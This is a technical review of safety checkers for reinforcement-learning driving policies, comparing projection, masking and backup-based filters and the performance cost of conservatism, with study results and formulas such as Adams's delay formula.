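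Wang's policy sets the acceleration and the rate at which the car turns. The condition is linear in both, so projection becomes a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The constraints cover the cars ahead and behind, vehicles that cut in illegally, the speed limit and the edge of the lane or road. The lane marking is the edge until the gaps in the next lane are long enough, when the edge moves to the side of the road and the policy can change lane. Another constraint makes braking and cornering share the available grip, which the checker in Chen and colleagues' racing experiment failed to do.

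When the projection can change both acceleration and turning rate, its result also depends on their units. If these are m/s² and radians per second, changing the turning rate by 0.1 adds a hundredth as much to the squared distance being minimized as changing the acceleration by 1. But at 20 m/s, that change in turning rate adds 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Unless the designer rescales the controls, the projection will produce a swerve instead of gentle braking wherever either would satisfy the constraints.

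If another driver cuts in, there may be no action that satisfies all the constraints. Wang's system then no longer requires a full safe distance to the car behind, only that the two cars do not collide. It also allows more than one time step to restore a safe distance to the car ahead. The optimisation penalises this extra time, so the car still restores the distance as soon as it can.

Wang tested the system on the highD recordings and in a traffic simulator. The agent caused no accidents during training and reached its goal as often as an agent without the safety layer. On the same recordings, the Munich group's earlier checker for complete lane changes had lowered the success rate. Finer control and the shorter safe distance may both have contributed to the improvement. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang also tested masking with three discrete actions, and the agent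 reached its goal less often, perhaps because the choice was so coarse. Wang acknowledges that the assumed limit on how other vehicles move sideways is not formally correct, although this matters only for vehicles that merge illegally.

### Projection added to a trained driver

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, argue that barrier functions are hard to find when obstacles move and usually exclude many safe states. Instead, they compute one reachable set for all the actions the car could take, and track which action leads to which part of the set. Where the set overlaps an obstacle, they can work out which actions to forbid. A solver then looks for the permitted action closest to the requested one. Since a car can often pass an obstacle on either side, the permitted actions may form separate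 regions, and the solver also has to choose between them.

The researchers trained a driver with PPO and no checker. They then tested it with and without projection in 2,000 motorway scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of benchmarks for motion planning:

| System | Collisions | Reached the goal | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) | – |
| Projection | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) | 0.043 s |
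| Projection with similar constraints merged | 0 | 1,924 (96.20%) | 0.035 s |

With no collisions in 2,000 scenarios, the true collision rate is probably below about 0.15%. The car also reached its goal in 18 more scenarios with the checker than without it. At most ten of these can come from avoided collisions, so at least eight must come from scenarios in which the original driver neither crashed nor arrived. In one scenario, the driver without the checker changed lane too early and hit a lorry. With the checker, it changed lane just in time and reached the goal.

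The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the test result. The system plans 0.8 seconds ahead and replans every 0.4 seconds. Even with braking at 8 m/s², that horizon is long enough to stop behind a stationary obstacle only from speeds up to about 13 m/s. Kochdumper and colleagues state that the basic method guarantees safety only up to its horizon, and suggest combining it with a fail-safe planner. The good test result therefore depends partly on a policy that already avoided collisions in 99.5% of scenarios.

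With reachable sets computed in advance, the average solving time on a quad-core processor is about a tenth of the interval between plans. If a calculation takes too long, the car can continue with its previous safe plan or carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

The same paper includes a test on a real vehicle, an F1tenth model car 51 cm long, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s in this experiment. The researchers trained its policy without the checker on four maps that resembled the test course, and recorded the car's movements to set limits for the model's errors. The car hit an obstacle when driving without the checker, but avoided it and reached the goal when the checker was on. Each optimisation took 0.14 seconds on average on the car's own computer. At top speed, the model car moves 7 cm in that time, whereas a car on a motorway at 25 m/s would move 3.5 metres. The test shows that the method can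 work with real sensors and motors, but it is only weak evidence about full-size cars.

Finding the exact closest safe action may not matter much. Kochdumper and colleagues flew a drone in a simulated tunnel, using a policy from an earlier study, and compared their exact projection with that study's checker, which looks for safe actions by random sampling. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with exact projection, 7% smaller than the 1.22 m/s with sampling.

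### Masking continuous actions

Masking is simple when the policy has four options, but a policy that can request any acceleration has no list from which to remove the unsafe ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposed a first solution, which scales the policy's full range to fit the safe range. This only works if both ranges have the same centre. If the car's full range is −4 to +2 m/s², its centre is −1, but the safe range in the example is centred on −1.75, so scaling would not work there.

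Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, removed this restriction with three new masks. Applied to the example, they work as follows:

- The ray mask moves requests towards the centre of the safe range. Above the centre, the full range extends 3.75 m/s² and the safe range 2.25, so the mask multiplies the distance from the centre by 0.6. A request for +2 becomes +0.5, and a request for 0 becomes −0.7.
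- The generator mask lets the network output a number z between −1 and 1 and converts it to an acceleration of −1.75 + 2.25z. Every possible output is then safe.
- The distributional mask cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the safe range and scales up the rest, as in the example with four options. For requests distributed around +2 with a standard deviation of 1, the average executed acceleration is about +0.06 m/s².

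The ray mask brakes at 0.7 m/s² when the policy selects a constant speed, even though that would be safe. Projection would leave that action unchanged. The policy can learn to compensate, but only if the mask is in place from the start of training. The distributional mask preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions, but it needs a slower sampling procedure. Its learning update also omits one term because it is too hard to compute.

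Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four control tasks: reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle, flying a drone in two and in three dimensions, and making a two-legged figure walk. With each of the three masks, PPO learned faster and reached higher final rewards than without a mask. None of the tasks involved traffic. The masks also require the set of permitted actions to be convex, meaning that every action between two permitted actions must also be permitted. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side but not drive straight ahead, the set is not convex, and the system would first have to choose a side.

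A 2025 driving experiment found more mixed results for masking. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon compared nine sets of actions in CARLA. Their masks only prevent abrupt steering, by removing every steering value more than 0.2 away from the current one on a scale from −1 to 1. They do not check for collisions. A related method lets the policy choose a change in steering of up to 0.2 instead of a steering angle. The researchers tested the five most promising sets on 11 routes, with five drives on each. The table adds up their results for the different types of route. The target is 60% of the highest average reward that any method achieved.

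| Steering actions | Training steps to reach the target | Successful drives out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 values from −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.88 million | 35 |
| Five fixed values from −0.2 to 0.2 | 1.41 million | 35 |
| 11 values, masked | 2.75 million | 35 |
| Changes in steering, range −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.02 million | 43 |
| Changes in steering, range −1 to 1 | 1.66 million | 20 |

The mask slowed learning by almost half and did not raise the total number of successes. Choosing changes in steering was nearly twice as fast as choosing from all 11 values and produced the best result, but only with the narrower range. These differences may be less reliable than they look, because the trained policies always picked their most probable action, so five drives on the same route often ended the same way. For instance, the masked policy's 25% success rate on routes with one turn could mean that it mastered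 one of the four routes.

### A benchmark for the three methods

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared the three methods directly by giving each the same set of safe states. It tested them on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone in position in a vertical plane, using five variants of common RL algorithms with ten training runs for each. The substitution method picked a safe action at random.

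Agents using any of the three methods never left the safe set, whereas agents without a checker kept violating the limits even after training had converged. On the drone task, substitution earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. The researchers advise against projection unless a designer already has a barrier function or a similar formulation, because it was harder to implement and small numerical errors sometimes left the solver without a solution.

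Another weakness of projection is that it moves unsafe requests only to the edge of the safe set. In the barrier example, the car accelerates at +0.5 m/s² with 7.5 metres of room. If the front car brakes hard, the room shrinks to about 5.3 metres within a tenth of a second, and the car must then brake at about 0.9 m/s². After several unsafe requests in a row, hardly any safe actions may remain. The researchers suggest projecting to a point inside the edge and letting the system learn how far inside it should be.

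Kochdumper and colleagues argue, by contrast, that the agent may never complete its task if the substitute action is very different from the one it requested. Both arguments can be right in different situations. A random safe action does little harm to a drone that only has to hover, and it adds variety to the training data. On a motorway, a random acceleration between −4 and +0.5 m/s² would usually mean braking, sometimes hard, with other cars close behind. The benchmark has no moving obstacles, so it doesn't show which method is best in traffic.

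Evidence from other applications is also mixed. The survey in the same paper cites an energy-management study in which a fixed fallback did better than random substitution, and an adaptive cruise control study in which masking led to slightly faster learning than projection.

### Which action to store

An RL algorithm learns from records of what happened. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the checker changes an action, the designer has to decide which action goes into the record. Suppose the policy asks for +2, the car accelerates at +0.5 instead, and the reward for that step is 1. The designer may also subtract a penalty, here 0.2 for each m/s² of correction, or 0.3 in total. The options are:

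| What the learner stores | Action and reward |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | +2, reward 1 |
| Proposed action with penalty | +2, reward 0.7 |
| Executed action | +0.5, reward 1 |
| Both | +2, reward 0.7, and +0.5, reward 1 |

Storing the proposed action causes the learner to attribute the replacement action's effects to +2. With projection, every request above +0.5 leads to the same motion and reward, so the reward doesn't favor a request of +0.5 over one of +2.

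A record of the executed action describes the car's motion correctly, but the policy might never have chosen that action. This is a problem for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that their data come from the current policy. If the policy's requests are normally distributed around +2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the policy is about 90 times less likely to choose a value near +0.5 than one near +2. Off-policy algorithms handle such records better because they can learn from actions that another controller chose. But the record doesn't show that the checker rejected +2.

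A penalty provides that information. With a fixed penalty, the policy can learn which requests are permitted and which are rejected. If the penalty grows with the size of the correction, as in Wang's system, the policy can also learn that +1 is better than +2 and approach the safe range step by step.

In the benchmark, storing the proposed action with a constant penalty gave the highest rewards and the lowest intervention rates for both substitution and projection. These agents also did better than the average agent without a checker. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the proposed one, helped with projection but hurt with substitution, especially with PPO, probably because substitution changes actions more, so the executed action is even less typical of the policy. The researchers recommend using the penalty where possible and storing executed actions only for off-policy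 algorithms.

They also warn that a penalty can go wrong in other tasks. In traffic, for example, a policy might avoid all penalties by staying far behind every other car and never changing lane. When actions are discrete, masking removes the need to choose between storing the proposed action and the executed one, because the policy can only propose actions that the car will execute.

### Relying on the checker

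A policy that gets the same reward for safe and unsafe requests may come to depend on the checker. The clearest example in driving is the Munich group's 2020 lane-change study, in which policies trained with the checker collided in about a quarter of scenarios when tested without it. The checker masked unsafe actions, so the learner never experienced their consequences and could not learn that they were bad.

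The drone in the tunnel may be another case. According to the survey, the researchers who trained its policy stored the proposed actions without a penalty. When Kochdumper and colleagues flew the drone, both checkers corrected the policy in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps, or 88%. The policy chose a general direction, and the checker did most of the flying.

A policy can acceptably depend on the safety checker as long as the checker always runs and its assumptions hold. But if a sensor fails or another driver does something outside the checker's model, a policy that depends on the checker provides no backup.

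Policies trained with a checker can also drive safely without it, as Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) found in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* when they removed the checker for testing. The task was to follow another car in a single lane with a time gap of 2 seconds. The checker, which they call a safety cage, calculates one minimum braking level from the time gap and another from the time to collision. The car then brakes at the highest of these two levels and the policy's own.

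For example, if a car travelling at 20 m/s is 24 metres behind another and closing at 12 m/s, the time gap of 1.2 seconds requires at least 40% of full braking, and the time to collision of 2 seconds requires at least 25%. If the policy outputs 10%, the safety cage raises it to 40%. This is the smallest change that satisfies both rules, so the safety cage is a simple form of projection.

Each time the safety cage intervened, the policy lost 0.1 points. The best policies earned about 7,500 points in a five-minute drive of 7,500 time steps, so the penalty was about a tenth of their average reward per step. The policy without a safety cage crashed 30 times during 5,000 training drives, while the one with both the cage and the penalty never crashed. The policy with the penalty also learned faster than the one with only the cage, although all three eventually reached the same reward.

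Kuutti and colleagues then switched the cages off and tested each policy for up to ten hours in a different simulator from the one used for training. They also repeated the experiment with a much smaller neural network, which they had deliberately not tuned:

| Policy, tested without a safety cage | Collisions in 120 drives | Shortest time gap | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, trained without cage | 0 | 1.53 s | 15.3 m |
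| Large network, trained with cage | 0 | 1.69 s | 13.4 m |
| Small network, trained without cage | 120 | 0 s | 0 m |
| Small network, trained with cage | 0 | 0.79 s | 5.8 m |

The cage made little difference for the large network. With the cage, the shortest time gap was slightly longer, but the shortest distance was smaller. The small network could not learn the task without the cage. After training with it, the network drove without a collision, even when another RL agent that had learned to provoke collisions controlled the car in front.

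The penalty may be why these policies did not depend on the checker, since they lost reward whenever they left the braking to it. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the researchers did not report testing the policy trained with the cage but without the penalty. The task was also much easier than changing lanes. The policy had only one car to watch, and it received the time gap, which one of the two braking rules uses, as a direct input.

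### Adding the checker before or after training

A policy trained with the checker may come to depend on it, which is one reason to add the checker only for deployment. The projection test with 2,000 scenarios used this approach, and the goal-reaching rate did not fall. In the lane-change study, policies given the checker only after training performed as well as the best policy trained with it.

Kochdumper and colleagues compared both approaches on a simulated drone. The drone had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden area, so it could not both follow the path perfectly and stay safe. They trained one policy with the checker, a second with no information about the forbidden area, and a third with a penalty for entering it but no checker.

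The first two policies needed about 400,000 training steps. The policy trained with only a penalty needed 2 million and still entered the forbidden area in the final test. When the researchers added the checker to the second policy after training, it also stayed out of the forbidden area, but the policy trained with the checker flew a smoother path. That policy had learned where the limits were, while the second policy kept steering towards the forbidden area until the checker turned it away. Only the policy trained with the checker avoided every violation during training, which would be essential for training on a real vehicle.

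## How a checker changes driving performance

Whether a checker makes a car slower or less successful depends on what the car is compared with. A driver that accepts some crashes can get more reward than any safe driver, and a safe driver can get more than an overcautious checker allows. Trained policies usually get less than the maximum possible reward in each case.

### Three optima

Take again the hypothetical merge in which a completed attempt earns 1, an abandoned one earns 0 and a crash costs 100. It has three different optima:

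- The best policy by reward alone is the bold one. It completes 99% of its merges, crashes once in 10,000 attempts and earns 0.98 on average.
- The best truly safe policy never crashes, completes 95% of its merges and earns 0.95.
- The best policy that the checker permits may earn less still. Suppose the checker underestimates the car's brakes and therefore also rejects some safe gaps. If the car can then complete at most 90% of its merges, it earns 0.90.

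The best safe policy scores 0.03 below the bold one, and no method that rules out crashes can recover that loss. Being more cautious than safety requires lowers the score by a further 0.05, which a better estimate of the brakes could recover.

A checker that lets unsafe actions through can seem to reduce performance very little by this measure. If it permitted the bold merges, its best policy would earn 0.98. A small reduction is therefore desirable only if the checker also prevents the crashes.

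Restricting a car's actions cannot raise its best possible performance, because a car without a checker could choose the same actions. But experiments compare trained policies, which can fall short of this optimum because training stops after a limited number of drives. Suppose the optimum is 0.98 without a checker and 0.90 with one, and the trained policies reach 0.78 and 0.85. The checker lowers the optimum by 0.08 but reduces the shortfall from 0.20 to 0.05, so the result improves by 0.07. A checker improves the trained policy whenever it reduces the shortfall by more than it lowers the optimum.

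A checker can improve driving performance during training by preventing crashes that would cut drives short and by leaving fewer actions to try. It can also correct a finished policy's remaining errors, which is probably why Kochdumper and colleagues' motorway driver reached its goal slightly more often with projection than without.

### A perfect filter

In October 2025, a team from Princeton and Johns Hopkins proved that a perfect checker has no price of conservatism at all. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, start from a decision problem with a hard constraint:

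maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to Pr(no failure at any time) = 1.

A failure is any state that the designer declares unacceptable, such as a collision. The constraint requires the car to avoid failure with probability exactly 1, which rules out even a one-in-a-billion risk. Let Ω\* be the largest controlled-invariant set, which contains every state from which the car can avoid failure forever, and let A_safe(s) be the safe action set, which contains the actions in state s that keep the car inside Ω\*.

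A perfect filter φ receives the state and the proposed action and returns the action that the car executes. It has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is always in A_safe(s).
- If a is already in A_safe(s), then φ(s, a) = a.

It therefore intervenes only when safety would otherwise be lost.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy may request any action, and the reward and next state result from the filtered action φ(s, a). The learner therefore faces an ordinary RL problem without constraints, in which requesting an unsafe acceleration has the effect of its replacement.

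The main theorem has three parts:

1. The car stays inside Ω\* throughout training, whichever RL algorithm the designer uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered problem.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the optimum in the filtered problem, then the same policy, executed through the same filter, comes within ε of the best safe policy.

The proof of the third part compares two equations for the best achievable value V(s) of a state. In the safe problem it is

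V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ],

and in the filtered problem it is

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The filter turns every request into a safe action and leaves every safe action alone, so both maxima run over the same executed actions. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, such an equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

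In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 60 metres from a stationary queue, and only accelerations of −2 and −4 m/s² are safe. Suppose the best total reward is 7 after −2 and 5 after −4. If the filter substitutes −4 for unsafe requests, the requests +2, 0, −2 and −4 are worth 5, 5, 7 and 5. If it projects unsafe requests to −2, the nearest safe action, they are worth 7, 7, 7 and 5. The maximum is 7 either way, so the choice between substitution and projection does not affect the optimum under a perfect filter, although it can affect how quickly the learner reaches it. A penalty for interventions does not change the optimum either, because the policy can avoid the penalty by requesting the best safe action itself.

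The theorem does not eliminate the performance lost by requiring safety. When Oh and colleagues write that the trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent", they are comparing with the best safe policy. The bold driver in the merging example would still earn more reward than that policy.

The researchers tested the theory on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In one, a small three-wheeled robot had to reach a goal among four fixed pillars, and in the other it had to drive round a circle as fast as possible. In both, it had to stay inside a square wall. An exact filter was too hard to compute, so the researchers first trained a fallback policy and a safety score with RL, then built two approximate filters from them. The first allows an action if the safety score is high enough. The second simulates the action followed by up to 100 steps of the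 fallback policy, and allows the action if the robot safely slows almost to a stop.

The baselines were an unfiltered policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), whose drives ended at the first violation, and CPO, a constrained RL method. Over five training runs per method, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The score-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On the goal task, both filters led to about the same final reward as unfiltered SAC. On the circling task, the policy with the simulation-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more reward than the others. The filter cannot have raised the best achievable reward, so it must have helped the policy learn. Oh and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered robot touched the wall because it was pushing for speed, while the filter kept the robot's training on useful, safe paths.

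These tasks are much easier to make safe than driving in traffic, because nothing else moves and the robot can stop anywhere. The zero violations also cover only the training of the task policies, not that of the fallback, which needed 2 million training steps of its own, 13 to 20 times the number allotted to each task.

### Where traffic breaks the assumptions

The perfect filter is the hardest assumption to meet. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Position and speed along two axes give four variables per vehicle, so a merge with the ego vehicle and five neighbours has 24. A practical checker therefore has to approximate Ω\*.

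If the approximation is a smaller controlled-invariant set, and the checker passes every action that keeps the car inside it, the same proof still holds. Training can then find the best policy within the smaller set, but the car loses any extra reward it could earn only by leaving that set. The theorem does not limit how much reward is lost to this conservatism. If the approximation includes states from which the car cannot avoid a crash, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

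The theorem also assumes that Ω\* is not empty, so the designer has to exclude some behaviour of other drivers from the model, just as a shield can have no winning region if the model includes tailgaters. Oh and colleagues defend this as normal engineering practice, in which the designer specifies the conditions under which a system must never fail. The guarantee covers only the modelled traffic, so a driver who behaves in a way the model excludes can still cause a crash.

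The environment must also stay the same, and the checker must have access to its state. Rain changes road friction, other drivers' intentions can't be observed, and sensor data can arrive late. Two situations that give the checker identical inputs may therefore differ in which actions are safe. Training also has to start from safe states, but a recorded traffic scene may begin with two cars already too close together.

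Finally, the result describes what happens in the limit of training, so a designer with a fixed training budget cannot use it to tell how close to the optimum the policy will get. The convergence proofs that Oh and colleagues cite cover methods such as Q-learning with a table of values. Neural-network drivers generally have no such proof.

### Why checkers reject safe actions

A worst-case assumption about other drivers is the most obvious source of conservatism. In the RSS example, assuming that the front car could stop instantly increased the required gap from 58 to 97 metres. The effect is stronger when a checker assumes the worst of several drivers at once. During a merge, the car ahead may brake hard, or the car behind may speed up. The ego vehicle can use the free space behind it in the first case and the free space ahead of it in the second, but neither response works if both happen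 together. If each event occurs independently in one merge out of 1,000, a rule that covers both reserves space for a combination that occurs in one merge out of a million.

Wide prediction bounds have a similar effect even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 40 metres from the point where its path crosses the ego vehicle's. If the checker assumes an acceleration between −0.5 and +0.5 m/s², the front of the car will arrive in 3.7 to 4.5 seconds, and the ego vehicle can plan to cross soon afterwards. With bounds of −2 and +2 m/s², the car may arrive after 3.1 seconds, or it may stop after 25 metres and set off again at any time. The checker then cannot approve a plan to cross behind the car until it has visibly passed.

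A long horizon can add to the problem if the checker assumes that the car repeats the proposed action at every step. If two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 40 metres apart, and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 1 metre in the first second and by 36 metres over six seconds. With a required minimum gap of 10 metres, the action passes under a five-second horizon but fails under a six-second one, although the policy could stop accelerating after one second.

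When a checker simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a longer horizon lets it accept more plans. Stopping from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes five seconds. If the checker simulates only three seconds of braking and requires the car to stop within that time, it rejects plans from which the car could stop safely. How hard the fallback brakes matters as much. Braking at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 100 metres, twice as far as braking at 4 m/s². At that speed, a checker that relies on the gentler braking has to reject every action that leaves less than 100 metres to a stationary obstacle.

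### Two extra seconds at a junction

A small increase in the gap that a checker requires can cause a large delay. Suppose the ego vehicle waits to cross a road where cars arrive at random, on average one every 4 seconds. A human driver might cross in any gap of at least 5 seconds, a minimum that traffic engineers call the critical gap (Troutbeck and Brilon, *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*). A checker that allows for faster traffic or a slow start might require 7 seconds.

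W. F. Adams derived a formula for the average wait in 1936. Cowan (1984), in *Adams’ formula revised*, gives it as

E(D) = (e^(qβ) − 1)/q − β,

where q is the number of cars per second and β the required gap. With q = 0.25, the wait is (e^1.25 − 1)/0.25 − 5, or about 5 seconds, for a required gap of 5 seconds. For 7 seconds it is (e^1.75 − 1)/0.25 − 7, or about 12 seconds.

With random arrivals, 29% of the gaps last at least 5 seconds and 17% last at least 7. Raising the minimum from 5 to 7 seconds therefore rejects another 11% of all gaps, which is a large share of the usable ones. The car lets an average of 4.8 gaps pass instead of 2.5, and those gaps are also longer.

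The cost of the same two seconds depends heavily on the traffic:

| Average time between cars | Mean wait, 5-second gap | Mean wait, 7-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 1.9 s | 4.2 s |
| 4 s | 5.0 s | 12.0 s |
| 3 s | 7.9 s | 20.9 s |

A test on quiet roads could therefore show almost no delay from an overcautious checker. The extra wait is necessary for safety only if crossing in a gap of 5 to 7 seconds is dangerous. Otherwise, the checker is too conservative.

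The formula describes one isolated car. *Average Delay at an Unsignalized Intersection with Two Major Streams* starts from it and also accounts for the queue on the side road, where later cars wait longer. Real traffic is also not entirely random, since cars keep about 2 seconds apart and travel in bunches. Cowan therefore expects the formula to do badly when the road is busy.

His revised version models the bunches. With one car every 4 seconds in traffic that has just merged, it gives waits of about 16 and 33 seconds instead of 5 and 12. This is partly because his pedestrian starts judging a gap only 2 seconds after the last car. Upstream traffic lights also bunch cars, and Sydney field data in *Modeling of Pedestrian Delays with Pulsed Vehicular Traffic Flow* suggest that Adams's model can be less accurate downstream of the lights. The 5 and 12 seconds are best read as an illustration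 of how quickly the delay grows.

### Judging an action by its backup manoeuvre

Many checkers pass an action only if the car could switch to a prepared backup manoeuvre straight afterwards. The Munich group's motorway checker, for instance, adds full braking to every planned trajectory. *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, an April 2026 review by Kim, Menon and colleagues, shows how this test can reject useful actions even when the backup manoeuvre is sound.

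The review compares three filters. Each needs a backup policy, such as a lane change, and a set of end states in which the vehicle can remain safe. Each also monitors a nominal controller, which may or may not be a learned policy:

- Model Predictive Shielding (MPS) simulates the nominal controller for one update interval, followed by the backup policy. If the path is free of collisions and reaches a safe end state, the nominal controller stays in charge. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.
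- Backup CBF uses a control barrier function to keep the vehicle in states from which the backup policy would work if it started immediately. When the nominal action violates this condition, the filter projects it onto the nearest permitted action.
- gatekeeper tries many switching times. It looks for the longest period during which the nominal controller could continue before a successful switch to the backup policy, and intervenes only if there is no such period.

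MPS checks a single interval, which is one of the switching times that gatekeeper tries. So with the same models and settings, gatekeeper does not override the nominal controller in any state where MPS does not. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for Backup CBF, except for states on the boundary of the region where it does not intervene.

In one simulation, a robot must cross a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy steers the robot into a pocket in the side wall. Halfway to the goal, the robot may be too far from the pocket to get back in time, but close enough to the goal to arrive before the obstacle. MPS and Backup CBF keep sending the robot back to the pocket. gatekeeper holds the robot there for one pass and then lets it continue to the goal, because the goal also counts as a safe end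 state.

In the motorway simulation, the ego vehicle's own lane is clear. The backup policy changes to an empty lane further across, but a moving obstacle in the lane between may block the way. MPS and Backup CBF change lane unnecessarily, while gatekeeper finds that the car can carry on and change lane later if it has to. The table shows how much of the time the nominal controller's action went through unchanged and whether the vehicle reached its goal, over five trials per scenario:

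| Filter | Hallway | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8%, no | 60.8%, yes |
| MPS | 55.3%, no | 67.5%, yes |
| gatekeeper | 87.5%, yes | 100%, yes |

On the motorway, the car reached its destination with all three filters, and the extra interventions only caused some unnecessary lane changes, but in the hallway they made the task fail. Kim and colleagues chose scenarios that expose this weakness, and one of them, Dimitra Panagou, also co-developed gatekeeper. The nominal controllers were conventional, so the trials do not show how a learned policy would adapt to each filter.

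gatekeeper's permissiveness also depends more on prediction. If it approves six seconds of straight driving followed by a lane change, there may be moments within those six seconds when the lane change is blocked. A car that stops unexpectedly at such a moment would leave the ego vehicle without the backup manoeuvre on which the approval was based. MPS intervenes more often, but it keeps a tested way out at every update.

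When a computer checked the switching times in parallel, the search took an average of 1.3 milliseconds in the hallway and 3.0 milliseconds on the motorway, about the same as MPS. With a short search horizon or very few switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like MPS.

### Safe at every step and still off course

A series of individually safe decisions can also prevent a car from reaching its destination. Suppose a car in the left lane of a three-lane motorway is travelling at 25 m/s and is 500 metres from its exit. It has 20 seconds to make two lane changes, which take about 5 seconds each. If the checker rejects "move right" for the first 11 seconds because another car is alongside, only 9 of the roughly 10 seconds needed remain, and the car misses its exit even though every rejection was correct.

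*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, June 2026) tests a related weakness, in which the checker accepts commands that are safe but don't advance the car's mission. Tsai and Hariri added required checkpoints, restricted zones and a fuel budget to the motorway simulator highway-env. They then injected faults into the planner's commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or waste fuel without necessarily hitting anything.

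Their own monitor simulates each command over several steps. It rejects the command if the car would get into danger or could no longer complete its mission, and a fallback controller then keeps the lane and slows down. They compared it with monitors that check only local driving safety, in 108 runs per method:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 |
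| Simplex, which switches to a backup controller when driving becomes risky | 44% | 1.4 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 49.6 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules and driving safety, predicted | 73% | 5.4 |

The success rates have a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the differences among the first four rows mean little. Neither Simplex nor ORCA detected any mission faults. In a smaller test, Tsai and Hariri replaced the planner with an RL driver already trained for motorways. In 36 runs of each setup, it completed 28% of its missions alone, 25% with a local safety monitor and 75% with the mission monitor.

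The missions failed because the local monitors accepted commands that were deliberately made faulty, so these results do not measure conservatism. They do show that collision checks cannot be relied on to ensure that a journey achieves its purpose. Either the policy must ensure that, or the checker needs a description of the route as well as the traffic.

Looking further ahead made the mission monitor both more successful and less intrusive:

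| Prediction steps | Missions completed with faults | Interventions per run with faults | Feasible commands rejected without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the monitor detected problems late and then had to intervene repeatedly. The last column directly measures conservatism, which few studies report. It rises up to six steps, as expected, but falls at eight, possibly by chance. The success rates without faults are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per horizon.

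Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs in which the mission failed despite their monitor. The fallback had activated in all 30, and 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety. Slowing down in lane was often not enough to recover in dense traffic.

### Do checkers sacrifice performance?

The 2025 claim by Hu and colleagues, that checkers generally achieve safety at the cost of optimal performance, can mean two things. As a statement about optima, it is true of every method that excludes collisions, to the extent that safety has a price at all. Only the price of conservatism could count against checkers in particular, and the perfect-filter theorem shows that this price is not unavoidable. As a statement about trained drivers, the claim needs measurements, and these point in both directions:

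| Study | Baseline | Change with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, merging | Policy without a checker | Speed up by 4% to 11% |
| Yan and colleagues, merging | Plain RL policy | Completed merges up from 59.3% to 89.8% |
| Kochdumper and colleagues, motorway | The same trained policy without projection | Goals reached up by 0.9 points |
| Oh and colleagues, robot tasks | Unfiltered SAC | Final reward equal or higher |
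| Bouton and colleagues, junction | Ordinary RL with a collision penalty | Crossing time between 24% shorter and 52% longer |
| Krasowski and colleagues, motorway | The same networks trained without a checker | Goals reached down by 7.5 to 22 points |
| Krasowski and colleagues, city junctions | The same system with neither check | Goals reached down by 19 to 46 points |

The studies' results can't be ranked because their baselines differ too much. Kochdumper and colleagues tested the same trained policy with and without the checker, so their small gain comes from the checker alone. Yan and colleagues compared a plain policy with a complete system that also had extra networks and a different reward. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the training curriculum may explain part of the speed gain. A weak baseline also makes improvement easier. In Yan and colleagues' merging test, the baseline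 policy failed in four out of ten drives, leaving many errors for a checker to correct.

The largest losses occurred at city junctions, as one would expect from wide prediction bounds. This result is the best support for the claim by Hu and colleagues.

None of the driving studies measured the best truly safe policy, so they cannot separate the performance lost to safety from the performance lost to conservatism. The human drivers in the Munich group's motorway recordings offer a rough substitute. They all reached their goals, presumably without a crash, so in hindsight a collision-free drive to the goal existed each time. Most of the missed goals in that study were therefore probably due to conservatism or incomplete training. A strict definition of safety might still exclude some of the human drives, because the driver may have taken a risk that happened to turn out well.

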